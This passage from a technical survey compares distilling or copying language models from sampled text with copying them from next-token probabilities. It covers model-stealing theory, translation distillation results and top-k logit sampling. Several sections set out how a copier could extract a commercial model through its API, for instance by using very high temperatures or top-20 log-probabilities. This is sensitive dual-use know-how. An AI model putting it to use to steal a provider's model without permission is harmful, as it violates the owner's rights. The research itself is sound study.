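If the teacher's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the student learns (0.907, 0.074, 0.019), the same probabilities it would learn from text sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Its error stays at 0.21 however much data it is trained on. The bias disappears only if the teacher gives every token the same probability or gives one token a probability of 1.

The remedy is to penalise the squared difference between the logarithms, which Zhao and Zhu adapted from a loss that Ba and Caruana proposed in 2014:

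½ Σᵢ [log q(aᵢ | sᵢ) − log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)]²

This loss is zero exactly when the student matches every probability it has seen. Frequent tokens still count for more during training, but the target for each token is its true probability. With this loss, the student achieves the SA/n rate. Training on the text alone, without the reported probabilities, would also lead to the right distribution, but more slowly.

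### Students that generalise

The main limitation of these results is that the student is a lookup table, so nothing it learns about one context carries over to another. No copier could visit more than a negligible fraction of all possible prefixes, so even the soft-label bound becomes useless.

Real students need far less data because they use the same parameters for similar prefixes. A pretrained student also already assigns low probability to most tokens after a given prefix. The millionfold difference in the example is therefore a fair guide to the data needed to measure one unfamiliar next-token distribution from scratch, but not to the data needed for a training run. Zhao and Zhu list shared parameters and pretraining as open problems.

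They do sketch a way to start on the first. In a log-linear model, a token's logit is the inner product of a feature vector and a parameter vector. The total variation distance between two such models is at most the distance between their parameter vectors times the length of the longest feature vector. A student whose parameters are close to the teacher's therefore closely matches the teacher in every context, including contexts absent from its training data.

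In *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) study students that generalise in this way, but ask how large the student must be rather than how much data it needs. Their students are networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Let γ measure how cleanly the classes separate and ε be the acceptable error rate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they show that about 1/(γ²ε) neurons are enough with soft labels and about 1/γ⁴ with hard labels. When γ is smaller than ε, meaning the classes are hard to tell apart, the soft-label figure is lower.

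In another experiment, small networks learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was greater than 4. With four hidden neurons, soft labels gave 95.6% accuracy and hard labels 88.8%. With eight, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point (96.6% against 95.8%). Leaving out the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, which are easy to confuse, reduced the four-neuron gap to 2.8 points.

This is only indirect evidence about copying from text. The theorems give a sufficient number of neurons, so they don't prove that hard labels require more. The hard labels were also the true classes of the images, whereas a student copying from text gets the teacher's own choices as hard labels. Mandal and colleagues do show that soft labels can matter most when the student is very small and the task is difficult.

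### Enough data but too little time

A student may have enough data and still be unable to find the answer in a reasonable time. The standard examples come from hidden Markov models, which generate a sequence by moving at random through a chain of unseen states and emitting a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* notes that choosing the model under which the data are most likely would work well with a modest amount of data. However, nobody knows how to find that model efficiently.

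Some of these models encode a problem called parity with noise. In this problem, a teacher writes 100 random bits and then a final bit. The final bit is 1 if a fixed, secret subset of the 100 positions contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, except that the teacher flips it 10% of the time. A hidden Markov model with about 400 states can generate these bits, since it needs to remember little more than its position and whether the count so far is odd or even.

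In principle, about a thousand of these strings are enough to identify the subset, because the right subset predicts the final bit 90% of the time and every wrong one does so only about half the time. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, subsets to check, and near misses can't guide the search because even a guess that leaves out just one of the secret positions predicts no better than chance. Some methods are faster than checking every subset, but computer scientists widely believe that none is efficient.

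The puzzle becomes easy if the learner can choose the first 100 bits. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* suggests setting one bit to 1 and the others to 0, then sampling the final bit from the teacher. If the chosen position belongs to the secret subset, the final bit is 1 in 90% of attempts; otherwise, it is 1 in 10%. Fifty attempts at each position are enough to identify the subset with near certainty.

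Probabilities also make the puzzle easy, even if the learner can't choose any bits. A probability of 0.9 for the final bit the teacher wrote means the teacher didn't flip it, and 0.1 means it did, so the learner can undo every flip. Each string then gives an exact linear equation about the secret subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination can solve for the subset with slightly more than 100 equations.

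| What the learner gets | Approximate cost of finding the subset |
|---|---|
| Random strings | 1,000 strings, but no known efficient way to use them |
| Random strings, with the probability of the final bit | A little over 100 strings |
| Final bits for openings the learner chooses | 5,000 queries |
| Probabilities for openings the learner chooses | 100 queries |

Either kind of extra access turns an intractable problem into an easy one. A learner who can already choose the opening gains only a factor of 50 from the probabilities. However, the method in the second row depends on a special feature of this puzzle: removing the noise leaves a set of linear equations. In all the general results that follow, the learner can choose prefixes.

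### Low-rank models

Parity with noise belongs to the much larger class of low-rank distributions. For each length of opening, a distribution defines a matrix with a column for every possible opening of that length and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that opening. The distribution has rank r if, in every such matrix, r columns are enough to produce all the others as weighted sums. A hidden Markov model with r states has rank at most r, because an opening affects what follows only through the probabilities of the r states the model might now be in.

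*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* proves a separate theorem for each of its two oracles, both of which let the learner choose the opening:

- With exact probabilities and some random samples, an algorithm can learn any distribution of rank r over strings of T bits. The running time is polynomial in r, T and 1/ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the copy and the original.
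- With only sampled continuations, the guarantee is similar, and allows larger vocabularies, but the running time also depends on a mathematical property of the distribution that the paper calls "fidelity". (This has nothing to do with the fidelity of a copy.) The less of it a distribution has, the longer the algorithm takes.

The parity puzzle has enough of this property for the second algorithm to work. Some other hidden Markov models have exponentially little of it, and the paper left open whether a learner with only samples could learn them.

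Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, showed that a learner with the same sampling oracle can copy any teacher of rank at most r, with no other assumptions. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in r, the length of the text, the size of the vocabulary and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy is within total variation distance η of the teacher. The copy can then generate any amount of text without further queries.

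For each position in the text, the algorithm stores a small set of openings, chosen so that the distribution of continuations after any other opening is approximately a weighted sum of the distributions after these. To generate text, the copy keeps track of the weights for the text written so far. At each step, it uses them to compute the next-token distribution, draws a token, and converts the weights to ones for the next position's openings.

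Each conversion introduces a small error, and over a long text these errors can multiply until the output is meaningless. Liu and Moitra prevent this by correcting the weights at every step. The correction solves an optimisation problem to find the nearest acceptable distribution in KL divergence. They chose KL divergence because this correction doesn't push the copy further from the teacher, whereas one based on total variation distance might.

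Early in their proof, they show that a learner who can sample continuations of any prefix can simulate an oracle that returns exact probabilities, though for a distribution very slightly different from the teacher's. So for low-rank teachers, exact probabilities may save a great many queries, but they don't determine whether copying is possible in polynomial time. The learner gets past the parity puzzle because it can choose the prefixes.

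### Low logit rank

Large language models don't have low rank in this sense. For example, a model that can repeat its prompt when asked gives a different continuation for every prompt, so no column of the matrix is a weighted sum of the others. The rank is therefore as large as the number of prompts, which is 10⁵⁰ for prompts of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices from models' logits for many combinations of prompts and responses. For a wide range of modern models, a low-rank matrix was a good approximation, so the logits have a simpler structure than the size of the matrices suggests. The researchers could even generate a response to one prompt by taking a weighted sum of a model's outputs on unrelated prompts, including nonsensical ones.

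*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a second paper from the same group, turns this observation into a method for copying a model. The learner has the top level of access, a logit oracle that gives the full next-token probabilities after any prefix.

The teacher is assumed to have approximately low logit rank, which is defined using a matrix of its logits. Each row corresponds to an opening, and each column to a piece of later text followed by one possible next token. The entry is that token's logit after the opening and the later text, shifted so that the logits for the whole vocabulary average zero. Some matrix of low rank d must match these entries closely on average when the opening and the later text come from separate samples of the teacher's writing, so a few unusual texts may fit poorly.

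Under this assumption, the algorithm produces a copy within total variation distance ε of the teacher, with high probability. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of queries is on the order of

T¹³ d⁴ V⁴ / ε⁴

where T is the length of the text and V is the size of the vocabulary. The running time is polynomial in the same quantities. For 200 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a rank of 100 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 10⁶² queries. The theorem establishes that the problem isn't exponentially hard. It isn't a practical recipe.

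The copy consists of stored openings, as in the low-rank case, and a set of test continuations. To write the next token, the algorithm looks for weights under which the stored openings reproduce the teacher's logits on all the tests. During learning, it repeatedly checks these weights on fresh text from the teacher. If the prediction fails on a continuation, the algorithm adds that continuation to the tests and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction the earlier tests missed, and since there are only d dimensions, this can happen only about d times at each position, up to a logarithmic factor.

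The algorithm's queries stay fairly close to ordinary text, since each one joins the opening of one sampled text to a later part of another, with an arbitrary token at the join. Liu and Moitra's algorithm, by contrast, may submit some texts exponentially more often than the teacher would write them. This is harmless if the teacher's rank is exactly r, but a real model matches any such description only approximately, and the match may be poor on texts the model would almost never produce.

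Even so, the assumption is much stronger than the measurements support. Golowich and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, using 4,000 openings and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. As they raised the rank d from 5 to 500, the approximation error fell roughly as d⁻⁰·¹, so a hundredfold increase in rank removed only about 37% of the error. Their theorem needs the error to be smaller than d⁻⁹·⁵. They don't know whether a better proof could close this gap.

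A simplified version of the algorithm also produced a rank-4,000 copy of TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy wrote mostly readable English, with some lapses. In one story, an upset baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how closely the copy's probabilities matched the original's.

### Whether samples could replace the logits

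If the parity puzzle is as hard as it seems, random samples alone aren't enough to learn every model of low logit rank efficiently, because a model with a logit rank of 2 can contain the puzzle. Liu and Moitra proved that sampled tokens are enough to learn low-rank teachers if the copier can choose any prefix. Their approach doesn't carry over to teachers of low logit rank, because a weighted sum of logits can depend heavily on tokens that the teacher almost never writes.

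Suppose a teacher chooses between two tokens whose logits are 40 and 0 after one prefix, and 40 and 20 after another. The second token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the first case and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the second. If a million tokens are sampled after each prefix, almost certainly all of them will be the first token, and a student trained on these samples will treat the two prefixes as equivalent.

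Now suppose the copy has to divide these logits by 40 to reproduce what the teacher does after some third prefix. They become 1 and 0 in the first case and 1 and 0.5 in the second, which give the second token a probability of 27% or 38%. The difference was invisible in the samples but causes a large error in the copy. An API that returned the log-probability of every token would have shown the difference immediately.

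In this setting, probabilities may do more than save queries. A copier can estimate the logits by sampling, but the number of draws grows exponentially with the size of the largest logit. Golowich and colleagues point out that the copier can avoid this growth if the API lets users set the temperature as high as they like. At a high temperature, rare tokens become common enough to count, and the copier can multiply the estimated logits by the temperature afterwards. The number of extra draws is then only polynomial. By the standards of this theory, a company that withholds probabilities but allows very high temperatures therefore withholds little information.

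In December 2025, Golowich and colleagues left open whether a copier without control of the temperature could learn these models efficiently from samples at chosen prefixes. They gave a reason to expect a proof to be difficult. Scaling up the logits at the last position makes a teacher's final token practically certain, so a sample gives little more than a yes-or-no answer. An algorithm that learned such teachers to very high accuracy would also learn threshold functions of sparse polynomials, a family of yes-or-no functions, from queries alone. As far as they could tell, nobody knew how to do that.

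## Experiments in machine translation

The comparison between training on a teacher's probabilities and training on its text began in machine translation, where Kim and Rush tried both in 2016. Their largest teacher had 221 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. The student in a 2026 translation experiment had 600 million.

Kim and Rush trained an English–German teacher on 4 million sentence pairs and distilled it into students with 84 million and 49 million parameters. They also trained a Thai–English teacher with 47 million parameters on only 90,000 pairs and distilled it into a student with 8 million. All the models were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time.

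The word-level students trained on human translations. Half of their loss came from the teacher's probabilities and half from the words the human translator chose. The sequence-level students trained only on the teacher's translations, which it produced by beam search, keeping five partial translations at a time.

The two measures of success, BLEU and perplexity, gave opposite results. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a human translation. Perplexity instead measures the probabilities that a model gives to the words of the human translation. It is the exponential of their average negative log, so a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

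These are the results for the 84-million-parameter English–German student:

| Model | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity | Average probability of the greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student without distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, word-level | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

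With greedy decoding, the student trained by sequence-level distillation scored 3.5 BLEU higher than the one trained by word-level distillation, and it also outscored its teacher. With beam search, its lead over word-level distillation fell to 1.3 BLEU, so most of the advantage came from making good translations easier to find with greedy decoding. On Thai–English, sequence-level distillation scored 1.0 BLEU higher than word-level with greedy decoding but 0.2 lower with beam search.

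The rise in perplexity from 8.2 to 22.7 means that the sequence-level student assigns a typical 20-word human translation a probability about 700 million times lower than the student without distillation does.

### How a worse model can translate better

Kim and Rush's paper includes the German sentence "Bis 15 Tage vor Anreise sind Zimmer-Annullationen kostenlos", which means room cancellations are free up to 15 days before arrival. Suppose a teacher gives a probability of 0.4 to a translation that begins "Room cancellations" and 0.2 to each of three others, which begin "You can cancel", "You may cancel" and "You are free to cancel". Greedy decoding starts with "You", because that word has a total probability of 0.6, and produces a translation whose probability is only 0.2. Beam search keeps both openings as candidates and finds the translation with a probability of 0.4.

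A student that learns from the beam-search output is trained only on the "Room cancellations" version. It learns to give this version almost all the probability, so greedy decoding finds it easily. But if the human translator wrote "You can cancel", the student gives that version almost no probability, so its perplexity is very high even though its translation is fine.

Kim and Rush suggest that the student does better because it uses its limited parameters to model the region around the teacher's most likely translation, rather than every acceptable translation. This is probably part of the explanation. But they also fine-tuned the 221-million-parameter teacher on its own beam-search outputs, choosing for each sentence the output closest to the human translation. Its greedy BLEU rose from 17.7 to 19.6, while its perplexity worsened from 6.7 to 10.4. Some of the gain may come from using human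 translations to choose the training text, but the model was no smaller, so concentrating the probability seems to help greedy decoding whatever the model's size.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, reproduced the trade-off in language models that write open-ended text. They treated a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the true source of text, trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on 10 million samples from it, and then trained 135-million-parameter students on the teacher's text. They measured precision as the average log-probability that the largest model assigned to a student's text, and recall as the average log-probability that the student assigned to the largest model's text. When the teacher sampled at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1, the student's precision rose from −4.52 to −0.79, while its recall fell from −4.05 to −4.35.

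A model could maximise this precision score by writing the single most likely text over and over, so high precision doesn't guarantee useful writing. Even in translation, narrowing the distribution has drawbacks that an average BLEU score may not show. The survey *KD4MT* links training on distilled translations to poorer handling of rare words, less varied vocabulary and syntax, and more hallucination.

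Collecting several translations of each sentence can recover some of the variety. Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, distilled teachers with 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters into students with 65 million. Sampling gave worse translations than beam search. For example, the smaller teacher's English-to-Swahili translations scored 59.2 on chrF++ (another measure of overlap with a human translation) with beam search and 51.3 with a form of sampling that excludes unlikely tokens. Yet students trained on several translations per sentence did better than students trained on the single best one, even when the extra translations were worse.

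A copier with text-only access could do the same by sending each prompt several times. But Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues left out unrestricted random sampling, the only method that would represent the teacher's distribution without bias. The teachers' training had inflated the probabilities of rare tokens, so unrestricted samples were much worse translations. A copier who wants a good translator would therefore collect different text from the same teacher than one who wants a faithful copy.

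### Adding probabilities to the same text

Kim and Rush's main comparison changes both the labels and the training text. The word-level student trains on soft labels and human text, while the sequence-level student trains on hard labels and the teacher's text. Their combined method is a cleaner test because it keeps the teacher's beam-search translations as the training text and adds the teacher's probabilities at each position.

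| Student | Greedy BLEU: text only / with probabilities | Beam BLEU: text only / with probabilities | Perplexity: text only / with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 84 million | 18.9 / 18.7 | 19.0 / 18.9 | 22.7 / 10.9 |
| English–German, 49 million | 18.1 / 17.9 | 18.1 / 18.8 | 64.4 / 44.1 |
| Thai–English, 8 million | 12.8 / 13.7 | 13.4 / 14.2 | 125.4 / 67.4 |

For the largest student, training on the teacher's next-token probabilities rather than on text alone cut perplexity by more than half but left BLEU almost unchanged. Text alone would therefore have been enough for someone who wanted only the student's translations, but it would have produced a student with much worse probabilities.

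The teacher's probabilities improved the two smaller students' translations by 0.7 and 0.8 BLEU with beam search. When the students trained on text the teacher had generated, the smaller ones gained more from the probabilities than the larger one did. This counts against the view that a small student has too little capacity to benefit from a full distribution.

### When the student is larger

*Sentence-Level or Token-Level?* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2024) varied the size of the student. The experiments used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with students of 3 million to 146 million parameters and four datasets of 153,000 to 4.5 million sentence pairs. The table gives the word-level student's BLEU score minus the sequence-level student's, so a negative number means sequence-level distillation did better.

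| Languages and teacher size | Students smaller than the teacher | Same size | Students larger than the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, 38 million | −0.59 (3 million), −0.08 (9 million) | +1.25 | +1.53 (111 million) |
| English–French, 52 million | −2.31 (7 million), −1.06 (12 million) | +0.39 | +0.61 (140 million) |
| English–German, 83 million | −1.28 (28 million) | −0.28 | +0.05 (112 million), +0.10 (146 million) |
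| Arabic–English, 47 million | −1.55 (13 million), −1.50 (24 million) | +1.03 | +1.04 (84 million) |

In all four datasets, the advantage shifts from sequence-level to word-level distillation as the student grows. The crossover comes near the teacher's size, but not consistently. In a separate experiment, an English–French student with 18 million parameters, about a third of its teacher's size, did 0.61 better with word-level distillation. The two positive results for English–German are also too small to be strong evidence.

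Wei and colleagues suggest more broadly that word-level distillation suits "simple" scenarios and sequence-level distillation suits "complex" ones. They tested three kinds of complexity: a small student, noisy data and difficult decoding.

For the noise test, Wei and colleagues deleted, replaced and swapped tokens in the datasets. Word-level distillation did better on all four clean datasets, while sequence-level distillation did better on all four with heavy noise, by 0.33 to 1.42 BLEU. The students stayed the same size, so capacity alone can't explain the reversal, but complexity need not be the explanation either. The paper doesn't distinguish between noise in the source sentences and noise in the human translations. If the translations were damaged, sequence-level distillation had an advantage because it replaces them with the teacher's.

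The decoding test compared beam search with teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word after seeing the human translation up to that point. (The "teacher" here is the human translation, not the teacher model used in distillation.) With teacher forcing, word-level distillation scored 0.66 to 1.24 BLEU higher than sequence-level distillation on all four datasets. With beam search, sequence-level distillation scored higher on three. The paper also reports a sequence-level win on Arabic, but its scores there are 32.18 for word-level and 31.15 for sequence-level.

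Teacher forcing is an easier task, as Wei and colleagues say, and it is also almost the task that perplexity measures, since both depend on predicting the next word of a human translation. The result therefore matches Kim and Rush's experiment, where the word-level student was better at predicting human text and the sequence-level student was better at producing its own translations. A general notion of complexity adds little to this explanation.

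Student capacity is a better explanation for the size results, and independent evidence supports it. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou, Gu and Neubig, 2019) studied translation models that predict many words at once and so struggle to stick to one of several possible translations. The paper used a dataset that paired each English sentence with German, Spanish and French translations. Students trained directly on this dataset mixed the languages within a sentence. An ordinary translation model trained on the same data usually kept to one language, and so did students trained on its output.

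Zhou and colleagues measured how uncertain the translation of each source word was. The score was 3.67 for the full dataset, 3.30 after they chose one of the three languages at random for each sentence, and 2.64 for the distilled text, so distillation made the data more predictable than random selection did. In further experiments on English–German, more capable students did best with more complex distilled data, as the capacity explanation predicts. Students that write one word at a time need this simplification less, because they choose each word based on the part of the translation already written.

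A student's size relative to its teacher doesn't by itself determine which method works better, however. In *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026) distilled teachers with 209 million parameters, using between 6 million and 23 million sentence pairs. For students with 65 million parameters, word-level methods generally gave the best balance of quality and carbon emissions, and often matched the teacher's quality. Sequence-level methods became competitive for students with 16 million. The larger students were 31% of their teacher's size, close to the 34% for Wei and colleagues' 28-million-parameter English–German student, which did clearly better with sequence-level distillation. The student's absolute size and the amount of data probably matter too, though the two papers also used different quality measures.

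To avoid choosing between word-level and sequence-level distillation, Wei and colleagues added a gate that learns how much weight to give each loss. On German–English, the combination scored 39.30, against 39.15 for word-level distillation alone and 39.01 for sequence-level. During training, the weight on the word-level loss rose from about 0.72 to nearly 1, which they interpret as the student moving from easier to harder lessons. But a gate trained to minimise a weighted sum of two losses will also shift weight to the smaller loss, which need not be the more useful one for training the student.

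### From translators to general-purpose models

Attieh and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to copying a modern language model. They distilled Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters into a 600-million-parameter model, using 100,000 English sentences for each target language. The text-only student trained on the teacher's greedy translations. The other trained on the teacher's 20 largest probabilities at each position of the text it generated, similar to what an API with top-k log-probabilities would return. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network whose scores usually match human judgments better than BLEU scores do.

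| Teacher and target language | Teacher | Student before distillation | After training on text | After training on top-20 probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, Spanish | 86.28 | 76.06 | 77.88 | 80.76 |
| 8 billion, Icelandic | 51.77 | 28.30 | 48.18 | 47.99 |
| 4 billion, Spanish | 85.37 | 76.06 | 78.02 | 80.06 |
| 4 billion, Icelandic | 42.41 | 28.30 | 38.99 | 46.36 |

The student was 7 to 13 times smaller than its teachers, yet the probabilities helped in three cases out of four and made almost no difference in the other. One would have expected the opposite from the crossover in Wei and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the Qwen student was already pretrained, while the older students were trained from scratch. But Attieh and colleagues trained each student only once and updated only a small set of added weights, so the individual gaps could be partly due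 to chance.

Training on text also suits translation unusually well, because the source sentence determines most of the output's meaning. A request for a story or for ten business ideas has many good answers that share almost no words, so a student that learned only the most likely one would be a poor substitute for its teacher. A copier with text-only access also can't reproduce Kim and Rush's method exactly, because beam search needs the teacher's probabilities to decide which partial translations to keep. The copier would have to use greedy or sampled output, unless the API ran beam search itself.

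These experiments measure fidelity to the teacher least well. BLEU and COMET compared the students' translations with human ones, and Kim and Rush also calculated perplexity on human text, so a student could improve on every measure while matching its teacher less closely. Some students outscored their teachers. Attieh and colleagues' student, trained on the top-20 probabilities, beat its 4-billion-parameter teacher by almost four points on Icelandic, so it can't have been an exact copy.

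## Experiments with truncated and sampled probabilities

Attieh and colleagues' translation student was trained on the teacher's 20 largest probabilities at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Developers who distil their own models often truncate the distribution too, because they want to run the teacher once and reuse its probabilities, but the full distributions take up too much space. Llama 3's full distributions for a trillion tokens of text would fill 128 petabytes, according to *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025).

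Anshumann and colleagues tested how much of the teacher's distribution a student needs. They ran a teacher with 3 billion parameters over web text and trained students with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of that text. The students differed only in their training target at each position. One student learned from the next token in the text, as in ordinary training without a teacher. The others learned from the teacher's k largest probabilities or from all of them.

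| Training target | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Next token in the text, no teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 3 | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 25 | 2.82 | 3.2% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 100 | 2.77 | 1.1% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

The loss is the logarithm of the student's perplexity on the text. A fall from 2.81 to 2.75 looks small, but it lowers perplexity from 16.6 to 15.6. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the student is and how often it is right. (Another of the paper's tables gives 0.4% for the student without a teacher, so differences of less than a point mean little.)

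With 25 tokens or fewer, the student did worse than it would have without a teacher. Letting k, the number of tokens kept, vary by position helped somewhat. Keeping just enough tokens to cover 98% of the probability, up to a limit of 100, took 50 tokens on average and gave a loss of 2.78, compared with 2.80 for a fixed 50.

### Why the largest probabilities mislead a student

With the full distribution, the gradient for each of the student's logits is q − p, the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the loss simply leaves out the tokens beyond the top k, Anshumann and colleagues show that the gradient becomes

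- for a kept token: M·q(v) − p(v)
- for a dropped token: M·q(v)

where M is the teacher's total probability for the kept tokens. Suppose the teacher gives its top three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and divides the other 0.2 among the rest of the vocabulary. M is then 0.8. A student that already matches the teacher exactly should stay where it is, but its gradients for the top three tokens are −0.1, −0.04 and −0.02, and its gradients for all the others are positive. Training therefore raises the top three and lowers everything else. It stops only when the student's probabilities are the kept ones divided by 0.8, which gives (0.625, 0.25, 0.125) and nothing for the tail.

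This student is overconfident because it gives a probability of 62.5% to a token that is right half the time. It also has a high loss whenever the next token comes from the tail, which happens at one position in five if the text follows the teacher's probabilities.

At any single position, the top k tokens are still the best k to keep. If the teacher gives them a total probability of M, their rescaled distribution has a total variation distance of 1 − M from the teacher's, and no other k tokens have a larger M. But the error has the same direction at every position, so averaging over more text doesn't remove it. Anshumann and colleagues compared the gradients for one training batch of about a million positions. The gradient from the top 12 tokens pointed 58° away from the gradient for the full distribution and was 2.4 times as long. Even with 300 tokens, the angle was 30°.

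### Putting the missing probability somewhere

An obvious fix is to reassign the missing probability. Anshumann and colleagues tried three ways of doing this and measured how far each closed the gap between a student trained without a teacher and one trained on the teacher's full distribution.

| Where the missing probability goes | k | Loss | Share of the gap closed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
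| Nowhere | 50 | 2.80 | 5% | 2.2% |
| To all tokens equally | 50 | 2.85 | −73% | 0.4% |
| To one extra "ghost" token | 50 | 2.77 | 59% | 0.4% |
| To the true next token | 20 | 2.76 | 73% | 2.3% |
| To the true next token | 50 | 2.76 | 83% | 1.3% |
| To the true next token | 100 | 2.75 | 97% | 1.2% |

Spreading the probability equally fixes the calibration, but the student then learns that absurd continuations are as likely as merely unusual ones. With the ghost token, which stands for the whole tail, the student learns how much total probability to give the tail, but not how to divide it.

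The third repair adds the missing probability to whichever token comes next in the text. At k = 20, it reduces the loss from 2.83, which is worse than having no teacher, to 2.76. Some commercial APIs have returned 20 log-probabilities per position. This result suggests that such an API can provide almost three quarters of the benefit of the full distribution, if the copier accounts for the missing probability.

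Even this target is biased. If the text follows the teacher's probabilities, the next token in the example is one of the top three 80% of the time, and the missing 0.2 then goes to a token that already has its full probability. On average the target is (0.6, 0.24, 0.12), with 0.04 for the tail instead of the teacher's 0.2. The student is still overconfident, but training no longer pushes the tail all the way to zero.

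When the text comes from the teacher, a small change makes the average training target exactly equal the teacher's probabilities. The copier gives the top k tokens their true probabilities and adds the sampled token, with a weight of 1, only if it falls outside the top k. A tail token with a probability of 0.01 then gets a weight of 1 in 1% of cases, which averages to 0.01. An API that returns top-k probabilities with its text provides enough data for this method if it samples at temperature 1 from the whole vocabulary.

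*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) uses a similar method that takes extra draws from the tail and divides the missing probability among them. In a test with an artificial vocabulary of 200 tokens, the method's average gradient was within 0.2% of the full gradient, while the usual top-k gradient was off by 63%. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *ResOPD* (2026) apply similar corrections to reverse KL for students that train on their own text.

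### Rescaling both distributions

Many developers use a different loss, which rescales the kept probabilities of both the teacher and the student so that each set sums to one. This removes the scaled-up target, so a student with the teacher's own probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 correctly has a loss of zero. But a student with 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 also has a loss of zero, even though it gives the tail 0.6 instead of 0.2.

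Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, show what this loss omits by splitting the full KL divergence into three parts:

KL(p ‖ q) = M·KL(kept tokens) + (1 − M)·KL(tail) + KL(totals)

The first part compares how the two models divide probability among the kept tokens, and the second does the same for the tail. The third compares the total probability they give to the kept tokens and to the tail. Rescaling both distributions leaves only the first part. In the example, the loss therefore omits the second student's error in the totals, which alone adds 0.8 log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.6) = 0.33.

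Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, tested whether students drift in this way. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on the top 256 probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, using only this loss. The teacher assigned 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside the top 256. After 500 steps, the student assigned 7.8% to those tokens and was still moving away from the teacher. A student trained on the full distribution assigned them 4.7% and had moved slightly closer to the teacher.

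Adding the ordinary loss on the text's next token reduced the first student's figure to 5.4%, so in practice it is mostly this loss that keeps the student's tail close to the teacher's. Without it, the tail drifted much further when k was small, with an average gap of 28 percentage points between student and teacher at k = 16.

### Sampling from the teacher

Anshumann and colleagues prefer to draw 50 tokens at random from the teacher's full next-token distribution at each position, instead of keeping the top k, and use each token's frequency as its target probability. In the example, the top three tokens would appear about 25, 10 and 5 times, and tokens from the tail about 10 times in total. Likely tokens come up repeatedly, so 50 draws contain about 12 distinct tokens on average. Storing them takes about 36 bytes per position.

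A token with a probability of 0.001 appears at about one position in 20. When it does, its target is 0.02, which is 20 times too high, but the average over many positions is correct. On the same million-position batch, the resulting gradient was 4° away from the gradient computed with the full distribution and had the same length. The 300-million-parameter student reached a loss of 2.75 and a calibration error of 0.8%, almost exactly matching the student trained on the full distribution. Google has used a similar method to train its Gemma models.

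The researchers also tried drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and weighting them to correct for the uniform sampling. The resulting targets were also correct on average, but they were so noisy that training failed.

They then repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, trained on 100 billion tokens. The acceptance rate in this table comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. The rate is higher when the two models' probabilities agree.

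| Training target | Loss | Calibration error | Acceptance rate | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token in the text, no teacher | 2.37 | 0.3% | 71.1% | 55.6 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 4.7% | 73.0% | 56.6 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 1.8% | 73.1% | 57.1 |
| Sampled, about 12 distinct tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 73.2% | 57.5 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 0.2% | 73.4% | 57.5 |

Fifty draws per position are enough here, compared with 10 million in Zhao and Zhu's worst case, because the student shares its parameters across billions of positions and this sharing cancels out most of the sampling noise.

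The benefit of a teacher also shrank with more training. When the 300-million-parameter students trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, the loss was 2.48 with or without the teacher. Training on the teacher's full distribution still raised the acceptance rate from 64.6% to 65.8%.

### When truncation does no visible harm

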